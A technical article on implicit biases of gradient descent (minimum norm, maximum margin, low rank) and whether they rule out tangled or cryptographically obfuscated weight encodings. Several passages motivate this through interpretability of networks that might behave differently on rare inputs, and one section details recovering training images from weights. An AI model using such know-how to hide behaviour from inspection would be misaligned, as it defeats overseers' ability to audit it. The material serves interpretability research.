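# Minimum-norm, low-rank and sparse biases of gradient descent, and whether they rule out tangled or obfuscated weights

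## Why one function can be written in many different weights

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, its weights. In the simplest design the network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to every entry and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to each result. Most of the theory on this subject uses the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). One entry of a layer, together with its incoming weights and its activation, is a neuron. A network with a single layer of N neurons between input and output computes

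f(x) = a₁ ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_N ReLU(w_N·x + b_N),

where the w's are incoming weights, the b's are the added constants and the a's are outgoing weights.

Training adjusts all of these numbers until the network's outputs match a set of examples. A loss function L measures the mismatch as a single number. Gradient descent starts from random weights θ₀ and repeats the step θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η∇L(θ_{t−1}). Each step computes the slope of the loss in every weight and moves each weight slightly downhill, where η sets the step size. Practitioners usually add weight decay, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength. The slope of that penalty in a weight w is λw, so the penalty shrinks w by a factor of 1 − ηλ at each step.

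Networks used in practice are often overparameterized, meaning they have far more weights than training examples, so the data do not determine the weights. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) observes that many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly and most of them do badly on new inputs, yet gradient descent tends to find the ones that do well, even without a penalty in the loss. Such a preference among solutions is called implicit bias when it comes from the training procedure itself. Researchers have studied it mainly to explain why networks generalize, but it also bears on how a network's computation is laid out in its weights and whether anyone could read it there.

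Some of the preferences concern the rank of a weight matrix, the number of independent directions it uses. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1 because its second row is twice the first, so every output lies on a single line. Singular values give a finer measurement. A 2 by 2 matrix maps the arrows of length one onto an ellipse, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipse's two half-axes. For this matrix they are 5 and 0. Changing the last entry from 4 to 4.1 raises the rank to 2, but the singular values are now about 5.08 and 0.02, so the effective rank, which ignores negligible directions, is still 1. The sum of the singular values is the nuclear norm. The sum of their squares always equals the sum of the squared entries (for the original matrix, 25 = 1 + 4 + 4 + 16), which is one reason a preference for small weights and a preference for low rank are related.

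### Changes to the weights that leave the function alone

A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same on every input. The simplest symmetry reorders the neurons in a layer. For example, 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x) computes the same function as 3·ReLU(−x) + 2·ReLU(x), although the weights are in different positions. A layer of d neurons has d! orderings, or 3,628,800 for ten neurons.

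ReLU neurons also permit rescaling. Because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weight by c leaves the function unchanged. For example, 3·ReLU(2x), 6·ReLU(x) and 0.006·ReLU(1000x) are the same function. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one free positive factor per hidden neuron, in addition to the reorderings. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) concludes that the size of the weights alone indicates little about how complex the function is, since the same function can be written with arbitrarily large weights.

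Duplication splits one neuron's work among copies. Instead of 6·ReLU(x), a network can compute 2·ReLU(x) + 4·ReLU(x), or spread the same 6 over a hundred neurons. A wider network can also contain neurons that don't affect its output. For example, adding 0·ReLU(7x − 3) gives the network a neuron that detects inputs above 3/7, but nothing downstream uses it because its outgoing weight is zero. A pair such as 5·ReLU(x) − 5·ReLU(x) also leaves the output unchanged, because its nonzero outgoing weights cancel.

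The remaining symmetry needs two linear layers in a row, with no activation between them. If the layers are matrices W₁ and W₂, the network computes W₂W₁x, and for any invertible matrix Q the pair QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ gives the same product. Suppose both layers are the 2 by 2 identity matrix, so the two hidden neurons carry x₁ and x₂. Inserting the Q with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) makes the first hidden neuron carry x₁ + x₂ instead, and the second layer becomes Q⁻¹, which subtracts x₂ again. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, point out that each attention head in a transformer, the architecture behind language models, contains two such pairs. The head's attention scores depend on its query and key matrices only through their product, and its output depends on the value and output matrices only through theirs. Any invertible matrix can be inserted into each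 pair, chosen separately for every head.

For some networks, this list includes every way of writing the same function in different weights. Zhao and colleagues report that for tanh networks, under known conditions, reordering neurons and flipping signs are the only ways. In ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the same holds for reordering and rescaling, as long as no two neurons switch on at the same boundary. Deeper ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries beyond these. Experiments described in the survey found them more often as depth grew and less often as layers widened.

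By these completeness results, a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with no redundancy has essentially one encoding at its own width, up to reordering and rescaling its neurons. These changes leave each neuron's role intact. Tangled encodings become possible with spare neurons, linear pairs or depth, and trained networks tend to have all three. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) studies networks with one hidden layer, but describes redundancy from zero, constant or proportional units as a generic feature of feedforward components.

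*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) examines how much spare neurons let the pattern of hidden activity vary while the function stays the same. The pattern describes which inputs produce similar activity in the hidden layer, and neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers use it as evidence of what a network computes. In a one-hidden-layer network, the symmetries the paper considers change the pattern only by adding, duplicating or scaling features. Even so, two ReLU networks that compute exactly the same function on the XOR task (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1) can have nearly uncorrelated patterns. The attainable range widens with the number of neurons until it reaches limits that do not depend on the function. When the test inputs are affinely independent, as is typical of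 a modest number of images, a wide enough ReLU network can match any reference pattern almost perfectly, or almost perfectly invert it. With P test inputs, P(P−1)/2 − 1 extra neurons suffice, which is 44 for ten inputs.

### A bias over functions and a bias over encodings

Researchers mostly use the term simplicity bias to describe functions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, define it as a tendency to favor simple functions over complex ones. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, accurately predict which Boolean functions stochastic gradient descent will find by combining the probability that an architecture gives each function before seeing any data with how well the function fits the data. The prediction is about the trained network's input-output table, so two networks with the same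 table count as the same outcome even if their weights differ.

So a bias toward certain functions, however strong, need not imply anything about how the weights encode them. A training procedure could always find the simplest function consistent with the data, then insert a random invertible matrix and its inverse into every linear pair and fill the spare neurons with junk whose effects cancel. It would have no preference among encodings of that function. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) proposes a penalty on the high-degree components of the learned function, so that the measure of simplicity does not change when the weights are rewritten without changing the function. Such a penalty also cannot favor a readable encoding over a tangled one.

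One source of simplicity bias may even favor functions that can be written in many different weights. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) recounts work by Pérez and colleagues from 2019 on the map from weights to functions. The map is many-to-one, and under random weights some functions turn up orders of magnitude more often than others, with simple ones turning up most often. On this account, the favored functions turn up often because a larger share of weight space encodes them. Theiss and colleagues make the related point that harder tasks need not leave fewer ways to implement a solution if networks grow along with their tasks.

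A penalty on the weights is a different matter, because it acts on both levels at once. The concept that separates them is representation cost, the smallest sum of squared weights with which a given architecture can write a function f:

R(f) = min ‖θ‖² over all θ that compute f.

Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, states the link between the two levels. Minimizing a fitting cost C plus a penalty on the weights gives the same value as minimizing it over functions with R as the penalty:

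min over θ of C(f_θ) + λ‖θ‖² = min over f of C(f) + λR(f).

For a single ReLU neuron without a constant term, a·ReLU(wx), rescaling can change a and w but not their product. The sum a² + w² is smallest when a and w are equal in size, so R = 2|aw|. R is 12 for 6·ReLU(x) and 2 for ReLU(x), so the bias over functions favors the shallower slope. The bias over encodings favors the weights that reach the minimum for a given function, which for 6·ReLU(x) are a = w = √6. With w = 1000 and a = 0.006, the network computes the same function, but a² + w² is about a million.

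However, the equation compares only exact minima. If training stops short of the minimum, the network can compute the preferred function with weights that have a larger penalty than necessary. Ongie and Parhi say that their framework is agnostic about the optimization algorithm.

### Readable, tangled and obfuscated encodings

An encoding is readable if someone can match its parts to steps of the computation with feasible effort. The standard example is a small transformer trained to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113, which Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered in 2023. As Furman summarizes in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, the network places each number on a circle, combines sines and cosines of the two inputs using trigonometric identities, and scores each candidate answer c by cosines of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which peak when c is the right sum. Each step is visible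 in the weights, and removing a piece has the effect one would predict.

A tangled encoding mixes or duplicates the steps, which makes it hard to read, though not provably so. The hidden neuron that carries x₁ + x₂ when x₁ would have been enough is a very mild case. Furman compares tangling to a study in which researchers applied the methods of neuroscience to an old microprocessor. They could probe and disable single transistors, and the chip was built to run a program, but they made no progress in understanding it. A single transistor helped keep the score, draw a sprite and make a sound. This sort of tangling depends on the tools used to read the encoding, and a better tool might undo it.

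An encoding of a function is obfuscated if, under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient procedure can extract some fact about the function from it, such as whether the network behaves differently on some rare input. This is a far stronger property than being tangled, because it covers procedures that nobody has invented yet. An encoding that hides one fact this way may still reveal others. Whether such an encoding fits into a network with small weights is a question for cryptography.

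The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group working on AI alignment theory, does not require weights to be readable by a person. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, explanations would be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, and an algorithm would use them to estimate, say, how often the network produces a catastrophic output. Such an algorithm could use an encoding that no person can read, but an obfuscated encoding is unreadable to both. ARC also separates the conjecture that a useful explanation exists from the stronger conjecture that one can find it in about the time that training took, given the random choices made during training. This matters here because an obfuscated encoding may well have a short explanation (the plain circuit it started from) that nobody can recover from the finished weights alone.

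### The argument from training bias to readable weights

It is tempting to think that training rules out the bad encodings by itself, since tangling looks wasteful and training dislikes waste. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Training reaches weights that are small, low-rank or sparse.
2. Tangled or obfuscated encodings of the same function cost more by that measure.
3. The extra cost is large enough, and the cheaper encoding reachable enough, for training to avoid them.

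All three are needed, and they must use the same measure. For example, a proof that training minimizes rank does not help if tangling increases the norm but not the rank.

The evidence about which weights training reaches consists of theorems about idealized training and experiments on real training. Vardi's survey shows that the theorems vary in strength. In deep linear classifiers with one output, the hidden weight matrices approach rank 1 as the loss goes to zero. The guarantee is weaker for homogeneous networks. Their weights approach a direction that meets the first-order conditions for the smallest norm at a given margin, but that direction may not be even a local optimum. Vardi judged the bias poorly understood for networks with skip connections, which include most modern ones. Theorems about minimizers are cleaner with explicit weight decay. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of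 ReLU networks* (Martinet and Bungert, 2026) proves for one hidden layer that as the strength of weight decay goes to zero, solutions of the penalized problem approach, along subsequences, best-fitting networks of smallest norm. This result doesn't establish whether gradient descent finds those solutions. For two hidden layers, the paper constructs a fitting problem with no best solution, because the error can get arbitrarily close to zero but only if the weights grow without bound.

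The effect of tangling on the sum of squared weights and the number of nonzero weights can be partly calculated, and the results for the symmetries above are mixed. The table shows each change in turn, starting from encodings of two functions that have the smallest possible values on both measures. The first four changes start from 6·ReLU(x) with both weights at √6, which has a sum of squares of 12 and two nonzero weights. The last two start from a pair of 2 by 2 identity layers, with a sum of squares of 4 and four nonzero weights.

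| Change | Sum of squares | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder neurons | 12, as before | 2, as before |
| Rescale to 0.006·ReLU(1000x) | about 1,000,000 | 2, as before |
| Split into 2·ReLU(x) + 4·ReLU(x), each balanced | 12, as before | 4 |
| Add 0·ReLU(7x − 3) | 70 | 4 |
| Insert Q with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) | 6 | 6 |
| Insert a rotation by 45 degrees | 4, as before | 8 |

Idle neurons increase the norm of the weights. Duplicating neurons or rotating the hidden signals does not, even though a 45-degree rotation mixes the two signals as thoroughly as possible. Both changes increase the number of nonzero weights, but neither affects the rank, since multiplying by an invertible matrix never alters it. In a layer followed by batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values to a standard spread, shrinking only the incoming weights has no effect downstream, so every encoding can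 have an arbitrarily small norm in that layer.

General results agree with the arithmetic. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under a feasibility condition, choosing the smallest weights removes idle features from the activity pattern and scales each remaining feature by its contribution to the output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) finds that in two-layer linear networks, the smallest weights determine the hidden layer up to rotations and reflections. This removes much of the freedom, but the remaining rotations and reflections can still mix features across neurons. None of this yet shows how large the weights of an obfuscated encoding must be, and simple symmetries will not produce such an encoding.

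Whether training avoids the encoding with the higher penalty depends on how much the penalties differ and on the path training takes. Two encodings of one function have the same loss before the penalty is added, so an exact minimum of the penalized loss would exclude the one with the higher penalty, however small the difference. Real training stops before reaching an exact minimum. Vardi notes that even for a linear classifier, the distance to the maximum-margin solution generally shrinks only like 1/log T after T steps, so getting close takes exponentially many steps.

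Weight decay easily removes imbalances caused by rescaling. Without it, training a·ReLU(wx) with very small steps keeps a² − w² at its initial value, so an unbalanced neuron stays unbalanced. With weight decay of strength λ, this difference shrinks by a factor of e^(−2λt) over training time t, and rebalancing the neuron doesn't change the training loss. Farrugia-Roberts proves that in tanh networks with redundant units, paths of constant loss connect equivalent weights, though the norm may not fall along them. Two encodings that organize the computation differently may not be connected by such a path.

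Evidence about the size of the gap has to come from trained networks that someone has tried to read and from attempts to build obfuscated networks with small weights. Furman's opinion of the trained networks counts against the argument, because he regards the clean cases as exceptions in which unusually strong constraints happened to force the program into a readable form. The constraints were heavy regularization and a shallow architecture for modular addition, and sparse connections for some image-recognition circuits. He is judging from a handful of examples, not a controlled comparison. If he is right, the preference for low-norm, low-rank or sparse weights produces readable encodings when it is strong enough, but in most networks it is too weak.

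## Minimum norm and maximum margin

For a model with a single layer of weights, we can prove exactly which solution gradient descent reaches. The guarantees for deeper networks are weaker, but they concern the same preferences for small weights and large margins.

### Linear regression

Take a single neuron with no activation, f(x) = w·x, and train it on squared error with fewer examples than weights. Many choices of w then fit the data exactly. The loss is half the sum of (w·x_i − y_i)² over the examples, and its slope in w is

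∇L(w) = Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i) x_i.

This is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so every step of gradient descent adds some combination of the x_i to w. If w starts at zero, it stays in the span of the inputs, the set of all such combinations. If w is an exact fit in the span and w + v is any other exact fit, both give the same outputs on the training data, so v·x_i = 0 for every example and v is perpendicular to the span. By Pythagoras, the squared norm of w + v is ‖w‖² + ‖v‖², which is larger than ‖w‖². The span therefore contains only one exact fit, the minimum-norm solution, and gradient descent converges to it if its steps are small enough.

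Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 2) with y = 5. Gradient descent from zero moves along (1, 2) and stops at w = (1, 2), which has a squared norm of 5. The weights (3, 1) and (5, 0) fit equally well, but their squared norms are 10 and 25. Vardi notes that from any other starting point, gradient descent ends at the fit closest to where it started. Starting at (2, −1), it reaches (3, 1), because (2, −1) is perpendicular to x and gradient steps don't change that part of w. Weight decay would remove the (2, −1) component, since the loss has no slope in that direction to oppose the shrinking.

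Stopping early also acts like a penalty on the weights. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) draws on a result by Ali and colleagues that, for least squares, gradient descent started from zero and stopped after t steps gives exactly the same weights as a particular quadratic penalty. In a direction where the data have variance s, the penalty has strength s/((1 − ηs)^(−t) − 1), where η is the learning rate. This strength decays to zero as training continues.

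In this model, each function w·x has only one weight vector w, so gradient descent can only be biased toward some functions over others. A bias between different weights that compute the same function requires at least a second layer.

### Linear classification

The usual loss for classification has no minimum when the data are separable. For a label y of +1 or −1, let q = y(w·x), which is positive when the classifier is right. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−q)). If some w gets every example right, doubling w lowers the loss further, so the weights grow forever and only their direction can settle. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps

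w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a q of at least 1, and the remainder ρ stays bounded for almost every data set. The shortest vector with margin 1 points in the same direction as the vector of length 1 with the largest margin, so the direction of w approaches the maximum-margin separator.

This happens because the loss is nearly e^(−q) for large q, so each example contributes to the slope of the loss with a weight of about e^(−q). One of their test problems has positive examples at (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), negative examples at the mirror-image points, and 12 others farther from the boundary. Here ŵ = (0.5, 0.5). By the time w reaches 10ŵ, an example on the margin has weight e^(−10), and one twice as far from the boundary has weight e^(−20), about 22,000 times less. Almost all further growth in w comes from the examples nearest the boundary,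 the support vectors, and w becomes a positive combination of them. The same exponential produces the logarithm. If w = gŵ, then g grows at a rate proportional to e^(−g), and the solution of dg/dt = e^(−g) is g = log t.

This also explains why the direction converges slowly, at a rate of order 1/log t. The remainder ρ doesn't vanish but only becomes small relative to log t. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, improve the direction's rate to log t/√t for the exponential loss by enlarging the steps as the slope shrinks. They also show that convergence to the maximum-margin direction fails when the tail of the loss is too heavy. The optimizer also matters. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam converged to a different direction.

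Unlike in regression, the starting point has no influence in the limit. The part of w at right angles to the data still never changes, but it becomes a smaller fraction of w as w grows. In practice this fraction shrinks slowly. When Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, the norm of the last layer rose from 13.6 at epoch 50 to 27.5 at epoch 4,000. Any part of that layer that training left unchanged would therefore still have about half its relative size after 80 times as many epochs. Over the same period, the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, although the loss on them more than doubled.

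### The theorem for homogeneous networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to deep networks. Apart from mild regularity conditions, they assume the following:

- The network is homogeneous: multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^L. For a ReLU network without added constants, L is the number of layers. Skip connections break the property, and so do added constants beyond the first layer.
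- The loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic and cross-entropy losses do.
- At some point the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly.
- Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The theorem also covers finite steps, but only for smooth networks, which excludes ReLU.

Let q_i be the margin on example i and divide the smallest q_i by ‖θ‖^L, so that enlarging the weights cannot inflate it. Lyu and Li prove that a smoothed version of this normalized margin never falls from then on. The loss goes to zero and the norm of the weights grows like (log t)^(1/L), even more slowly than in the linear case. Every direction that the weights approach is a KKT point of this problem:

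minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to q_i(θ) ≥ 1 for every example.

Their proof left open whether the weights approach a single direction or keep circling among several. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that they approach a single direction by showing that the path of θ/‖θ‖ has finite length. Gradient flow spirals forever on some smooth homogeneous functions, so the proof needs a technical condition, definability, that excludes this behavior. Standard network layers satisfy it.

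KKT stands for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, who worked out the first-order conditions for an optimum under inequality constraints. A KKT point satisfies the constraints, and there are multipliers λ_i ≥ 0 such that

θ = Σ_i λ_i ∇q_i(θ), with λ_i = 0 for every example whose q_i is above 1.

The left side is the direction in which ½‖θ‖² grows fastest. The right side combines the directions that raise the margins of the tightest examples. When the two sides match, no small change can reduce the norm, to first order, without violating a constraint. Like a zero slope in a problem without constraints, this can occur at a saddle as well as at a minimum. For a linear classifier, every KKT point is the global optimum, but this isn't guaranteed for a deep network because its constraints are not convex.

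### Balance between layers

The smallest network shows how these conditions affect an encoding. Its output is ab for an input of 1 with label +1, where b > 0 is the incoming weight of a ReLU neuron and a is its outgoing weight. The derivative of ab is b with respect to a and a with respect to b, so a KKT point needs a = λb and b = λa. With ab = 1, the only solution is a = b = 1. Rescaled versions such as a = 1000 and b = 0.001 are not KKT points.

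Two weights a and b with a fixed product c have the smallest sum of squares, 2|c|, when |a| = |b|. This is because (|a| − |b|)² is never negative, so a² + b² ≥ 2|ab|. For a neuron with a vector w of incoming weights and an outgoing weight a, the smallest sum of squares for a fixed product |a|‖w‖ is 2|a|‖w‖. For a chain of L weights with product c, it is L|c|^(2/L), reached when all the weights are equal in size.

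Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so it doesn't create this balance. If the loss depends on a and b only through their product, and its slope in the product is s, then a changes at the rate −sb and b at the rate −sa, so a² and b² both change at the rate −2sab. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, prove more generally that the difference between the squared norms of neighboring layers never changes. Small initial weights make that difference small. In classification, the weights also grow, which makes the difference negligible relative to their squared norms, so the limit can satisfy the KKT conditions even from an unbalanced start.

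Gradient flow on two linear layers W₁ and W₂ conserves the whole matrix W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. For a pair of identity layers this matrix is zero, and it remains zero if someone inserts a rotation and its inverse between them. If they instead insert the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) and its inverse, the conserved matrix has rows (−1, −2) and (−2, 1). Gradient flow that starts very close to zero therefore cannot reach this second encoding, even without weight decay, but the conservation law does not rule out the rotated one.

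### Limits that are not optimal

*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) shows how far a KKT point can be from the largest margin. In one example, a network has two hidden ReLU neurons and is trained on two inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label +1. Suppose that at the start the first neuron is on for both inputs, with a positive outgoing weight, and the second is off for both. The second neuron gets no gradient and never changes, so only the first contributes to the output. In the limit direction, the first neuron has incoming weights (0, 2) and outgoing weight 2, so the sum of squared weights is 8. A network that assigns one input to each neuron reaches the same margin with a sum of about 3.9.

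The limit isn't even a local optimum, because bringing the second neuron slightly into use reduces the norm. If the two inputs point in nearly opposite directions, the ratio between the norm reached and the smallest possible norm can be arbitrarily large. The starting condition has a fixed positive probability under standard random initialization, but for these two inputs the angles give a probability of only about 6 in 1,000 with Gaussian weights. The paper also constructs a case where the limit is not a local optimum even though all four hidden neurons have nonzero weights.

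The positive results need stronger conditions. Fully connected linear networks of any depth do reach the global optimum. A two-layer ReLU network reaches at least a local optimum if every hidden neuron receives a nonzero input on every training example.

In another of their examples, training keeps two copies of a computation even though using only one would give a smaller norm. The network has two separate channels, each multiplying its own input by a chain of three weights, and it adds the results. The single training example is (1, 1) with label +1, and all weights start at 1. By symmetry the channels remain equal, so each supplies half the output. At margin 1, the chain formula gives a sum of squared weights of 2·3·(½)^(2/3), or about 3.78, compared with 3 for one channel alone.

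A short calculation suggests that approximate symmetry has nearly the same effect here as exact symmetry. Let u and v be the weights in the two channels. Each grows at a rate proportional to its own square, with the same factor for both, so 1/v − 1/u stays constant. If u starts at 1.01 and v at 1, the first channel eventually dominates, but u is only twice v once they have reached about 101 and 50. The output would then be over a million, and since the output grows like log t, reaching that point takes on the order of e^1,000,000 units of time. But if the weights start a thousand times smaller, at 0.00101 and 0.001, then v is only about 0.09 when u reaches 1, and its channel contributes less than a thousandth of the output.

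### Lazy and rich training

Researchers call training lazy when the weights barely move relative to their starting size, and rich when they change substantially. The scale of the initial weights largely determines which occurs. For example, raising the product ab of two weights by 1 requires each weight to grow by only 0.5% if they start at a = b = 10, but about tenfold if they start at a = b = 0.1. A wide network can start with large weights and still have a modest output, because the contributions of its neurons partly cancel.

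In lazy training, the network behaves almost like its linear approximation around the start,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀).

This is linear regression again, with the gradients ∇f(x; θ₀) in place of the inputs. With squared error, gradient descent finds the fit closest to θ₀, so it minimizes the norm of the change in the weights, not the norm of the weights themselves. The random initial weights barely change, and the learned function is encoded in small corrections spread over them. This encoding is likely to be hard to read, and the theory of minimum-norm solutions gives no reason to expect training to make it more readable.

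In theory, classification eventually leaves the lazy regime, because the weights grow without bound. Ji and Telgarsky trained a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden neurons on simple synthetic data. Its predictions kept changing long after it had classified every point correctly, and ended up far from those of the lazy approximation. But the initial weights can still affect the result after any practical amount of training. Vardi describes an analysis of linear networks with separate channels in which training stops at a fixed loss, such as 10^(−10). If the initial weights are large for that accuracy, training favors a small Euclidean norm of the overall linear function, whereas in the limit of infinite training it favors functions that use few inputs.

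The effect also appears in networks trained on photographs. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, trained two-layer networks with 512 hidden neurons on CIFAR10 and measured the stable rank of the weights, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. The stable rank never fell below 74 with a standard initialization, but with a smaller one it quickly dropped to 3.25 and rose above 10 only when the network began to overfit.

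### What the weights reveal

The KKT equation describes the trained weights as a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training example on the margin. For a two-layer ReLU network, the incoming weights of neuron j become

w_j = a_j Σ_i λ_i y_i x_i, summed over the examples for which the neuron is on.

Each first-layer neuron is thus a mixture of training inputs. Frei and colleagues prove that the encoding is completely determined in one setting. Their networks use the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant γ instead of setting them to zero. Only the first layer trains, and the training inputs must be nearly at right angles. The problem then has a single KKT point, which is also the global optimum. At that point, all neurons with positive outgoing weights are identical, as are all those with negative ones, and each is an explicit mixture of all the training inputs.

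Such a network is easy to interpret, but its decision boundary is linear, so a single neuron could make the same decisions. For Gaussian inputs, the condition requires roughly as many dimensions as the square of the number of examples. The neurons are exact copies partly because their outgoing weights are fixed and equal in size. If both layers could train, dividing the output unevenly among balanced copies would not increase the norm.

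Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, used the KKT equation to recover training data from the weights θ alone. They searched for inputs x_i and multipliers λ_i that make the weighted sum of gradients as close as possible to θ. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 500 images, either handwritten digits (odd or even) or CIFAR10 photographs (animals or vehicles), and recovered dozens of recognizable training images. This is plausible because the KKT condition gives one equation per weight, and the photograph network has about 4.1 million weights, while its training set has only 1.5 million pixel values. As the theory predicts, the good reconstructions were of images on the margin. The method also worked on a network with bias terms in every hidden layer, which the theorem doesn't cover. Small initial weights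 and long training both improved the reconstructions.

Weight decay gives an equation of the same form without a margin theorem. Wherever the loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖² has zero gradient, θ equals −1/λ times the gradient of the loss, which is a weighted sum of the network's gradients at the training examples. This argument requires neither homogeneity nor perfect accuracy on the training set. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extends the attack to multiclass networks, weight decay and other losses.

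However, the equation does not fully determine even the training data. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) shows that many data sets satisfy it for the same weights. Within a region where the same neurons are on, the gradient depends so simply on the input that two examples with the same label can be merged into a weighted average, or one example can be split into two on opposite sides of it. If the training inputs do not span the whole input space, the false examples can be arbitrarily far from the real ones. Successful reconstruction then depends on prior knowledge, such as the allowed range of pixel values, and in the paper's experiments the reconstructions got worse as that knowledge got weaker. Refael and colleagues also argue that longer training makes networks less vulnerable to reconstruction, whereas Haim and colleagues found that it improved their reconstructions.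 The two results are not directly comparable, because the theory in *No Prior, No Leakage* leaves out the prior that Haim and colleagues used on images.

Recovering the training data does not by itself explain what the network computes. The gradients in the KKT equation depend on θ, so the equation is a condition that the finished weights satisfy rather than a formula for computing them from the data. In deeper layers, it expresses a weight matrix in terms of the hidden activity that each example produces, which itself needs explaining. Even in the first layer, the mixtures of training examples are hard to recognize by eye. Haim and colleagues found that at most three or four of the 1,000 first-layer neurons resembled a training image, although their algorithm could extract dozens of training images from the same network.

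The equation also can't be used to distinguish between encodings of equal norm. Splitting a neuron into balanced copies multiplies both sides by the same factor for each copy, and rotating the signals between two linear layers rotates both sides in the same way, so if one encoding is a KKT point, the others are too. The attack could still uncover something important, for example if a rare behavior came from a few training examples on the margin, but it would reveal those examples without explaining the mechanism that responds to them.

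### How far the theory reaches

Earlier experiments suggested that homogeneity is not essential. Lyu and Li saw the normalized margin keep rising in a convolutional network with added constants, and Ji and Telgarsky saw margins converge in a DenseNet, an image network with many skip connections. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the theory beyond homogeneous networks. It keeps the definability condition, which residual connections satisfy, and uses it to prove that the weights converge in direction.

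Rudoler and colleagues write that rigorous analysis is still generally limited to simple settings, and they propose measuring the bias instead. If the loss still has a nonzero slope where training ends, they assume that the final weights minimize the loss plus an unknown penalty. The penalty's slope must then cancel the loss's slope, so they fit the penalty that comes closest to doing this. The method recovers penalties the researchers had added themselves, as well as the known effect of early stopping in least squares. They then applied it to networks that classify handwritten digits and were trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. A penalty on the sum of squared weights explained only a small part of the slope. Retraining with that penalty instead of dropout did not reproduce the original test performance, so a preference for small norm describes at best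 part of what dropout does.

Separability is harder to achieve in language models. The margin theorem applies only after the network classifies every training example correctly. A model that predicts the next word cannot do this when the same context appears in the training text with different continuations. Its loss then cannot approach zero, and the argument that the weights grow to infinity along a maximum-margin direction no longer applies. Any pressure toward small weights in such a model must come from weight decay or from the path that training takes.

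## Low rank

The simplest network whose weights can encode the same function in many ways has two linear layers and no activation. It multiplies its input by M = W₂W₁, so M is the function, and the weight matrices W₁ and W₂ encode it. Researchers call training such a network matrix factorization, and most of the exact results about low rank come from it. These results also apply to part of a language model, since each attention head contains two such pairs of linear layers.

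### The smallest weights that produce a matrix

Hidden neuron j has incoming weights w_j, a row of W₁, and outgoing weights a_j, a column of W₂. M is the sum of the matrices a_j w_jᵀ, one for each neuron. The balancing rule for a single neuron gives

‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² = Σ_j (‖a_j‖² + ‖w_j‖²) ≥ 2 Σ_j ‖a_j‖‖w_j‖.

The matrix a_j w_jᵀ has rank 1 and its only nonzero singular value is ‖a_j‖‖w_j‖, so its nuclear norm is also ‖a_j‖‖w_j‖. The nuclear norm of a sum never exceeds the sum of the nuclear norms, so the right side is at least twice the nuclear norm of M.

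To reach this bound, take the singular value decomposition M = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ. The u_i are perpendicular to each other and have length one, and so do the v_i. Give neuron i the incoming weights √σ_i v_i and the outgoing weights √σ_i u_i. Its squared weights add up to 2σ_i, and therefore

min ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² over all W₂W₁ = M equals 2(σ₁ + σ₂ + …).

Weight decay on the two factors thus acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) traces the identity to 2004 work by Srebro and colleagues.

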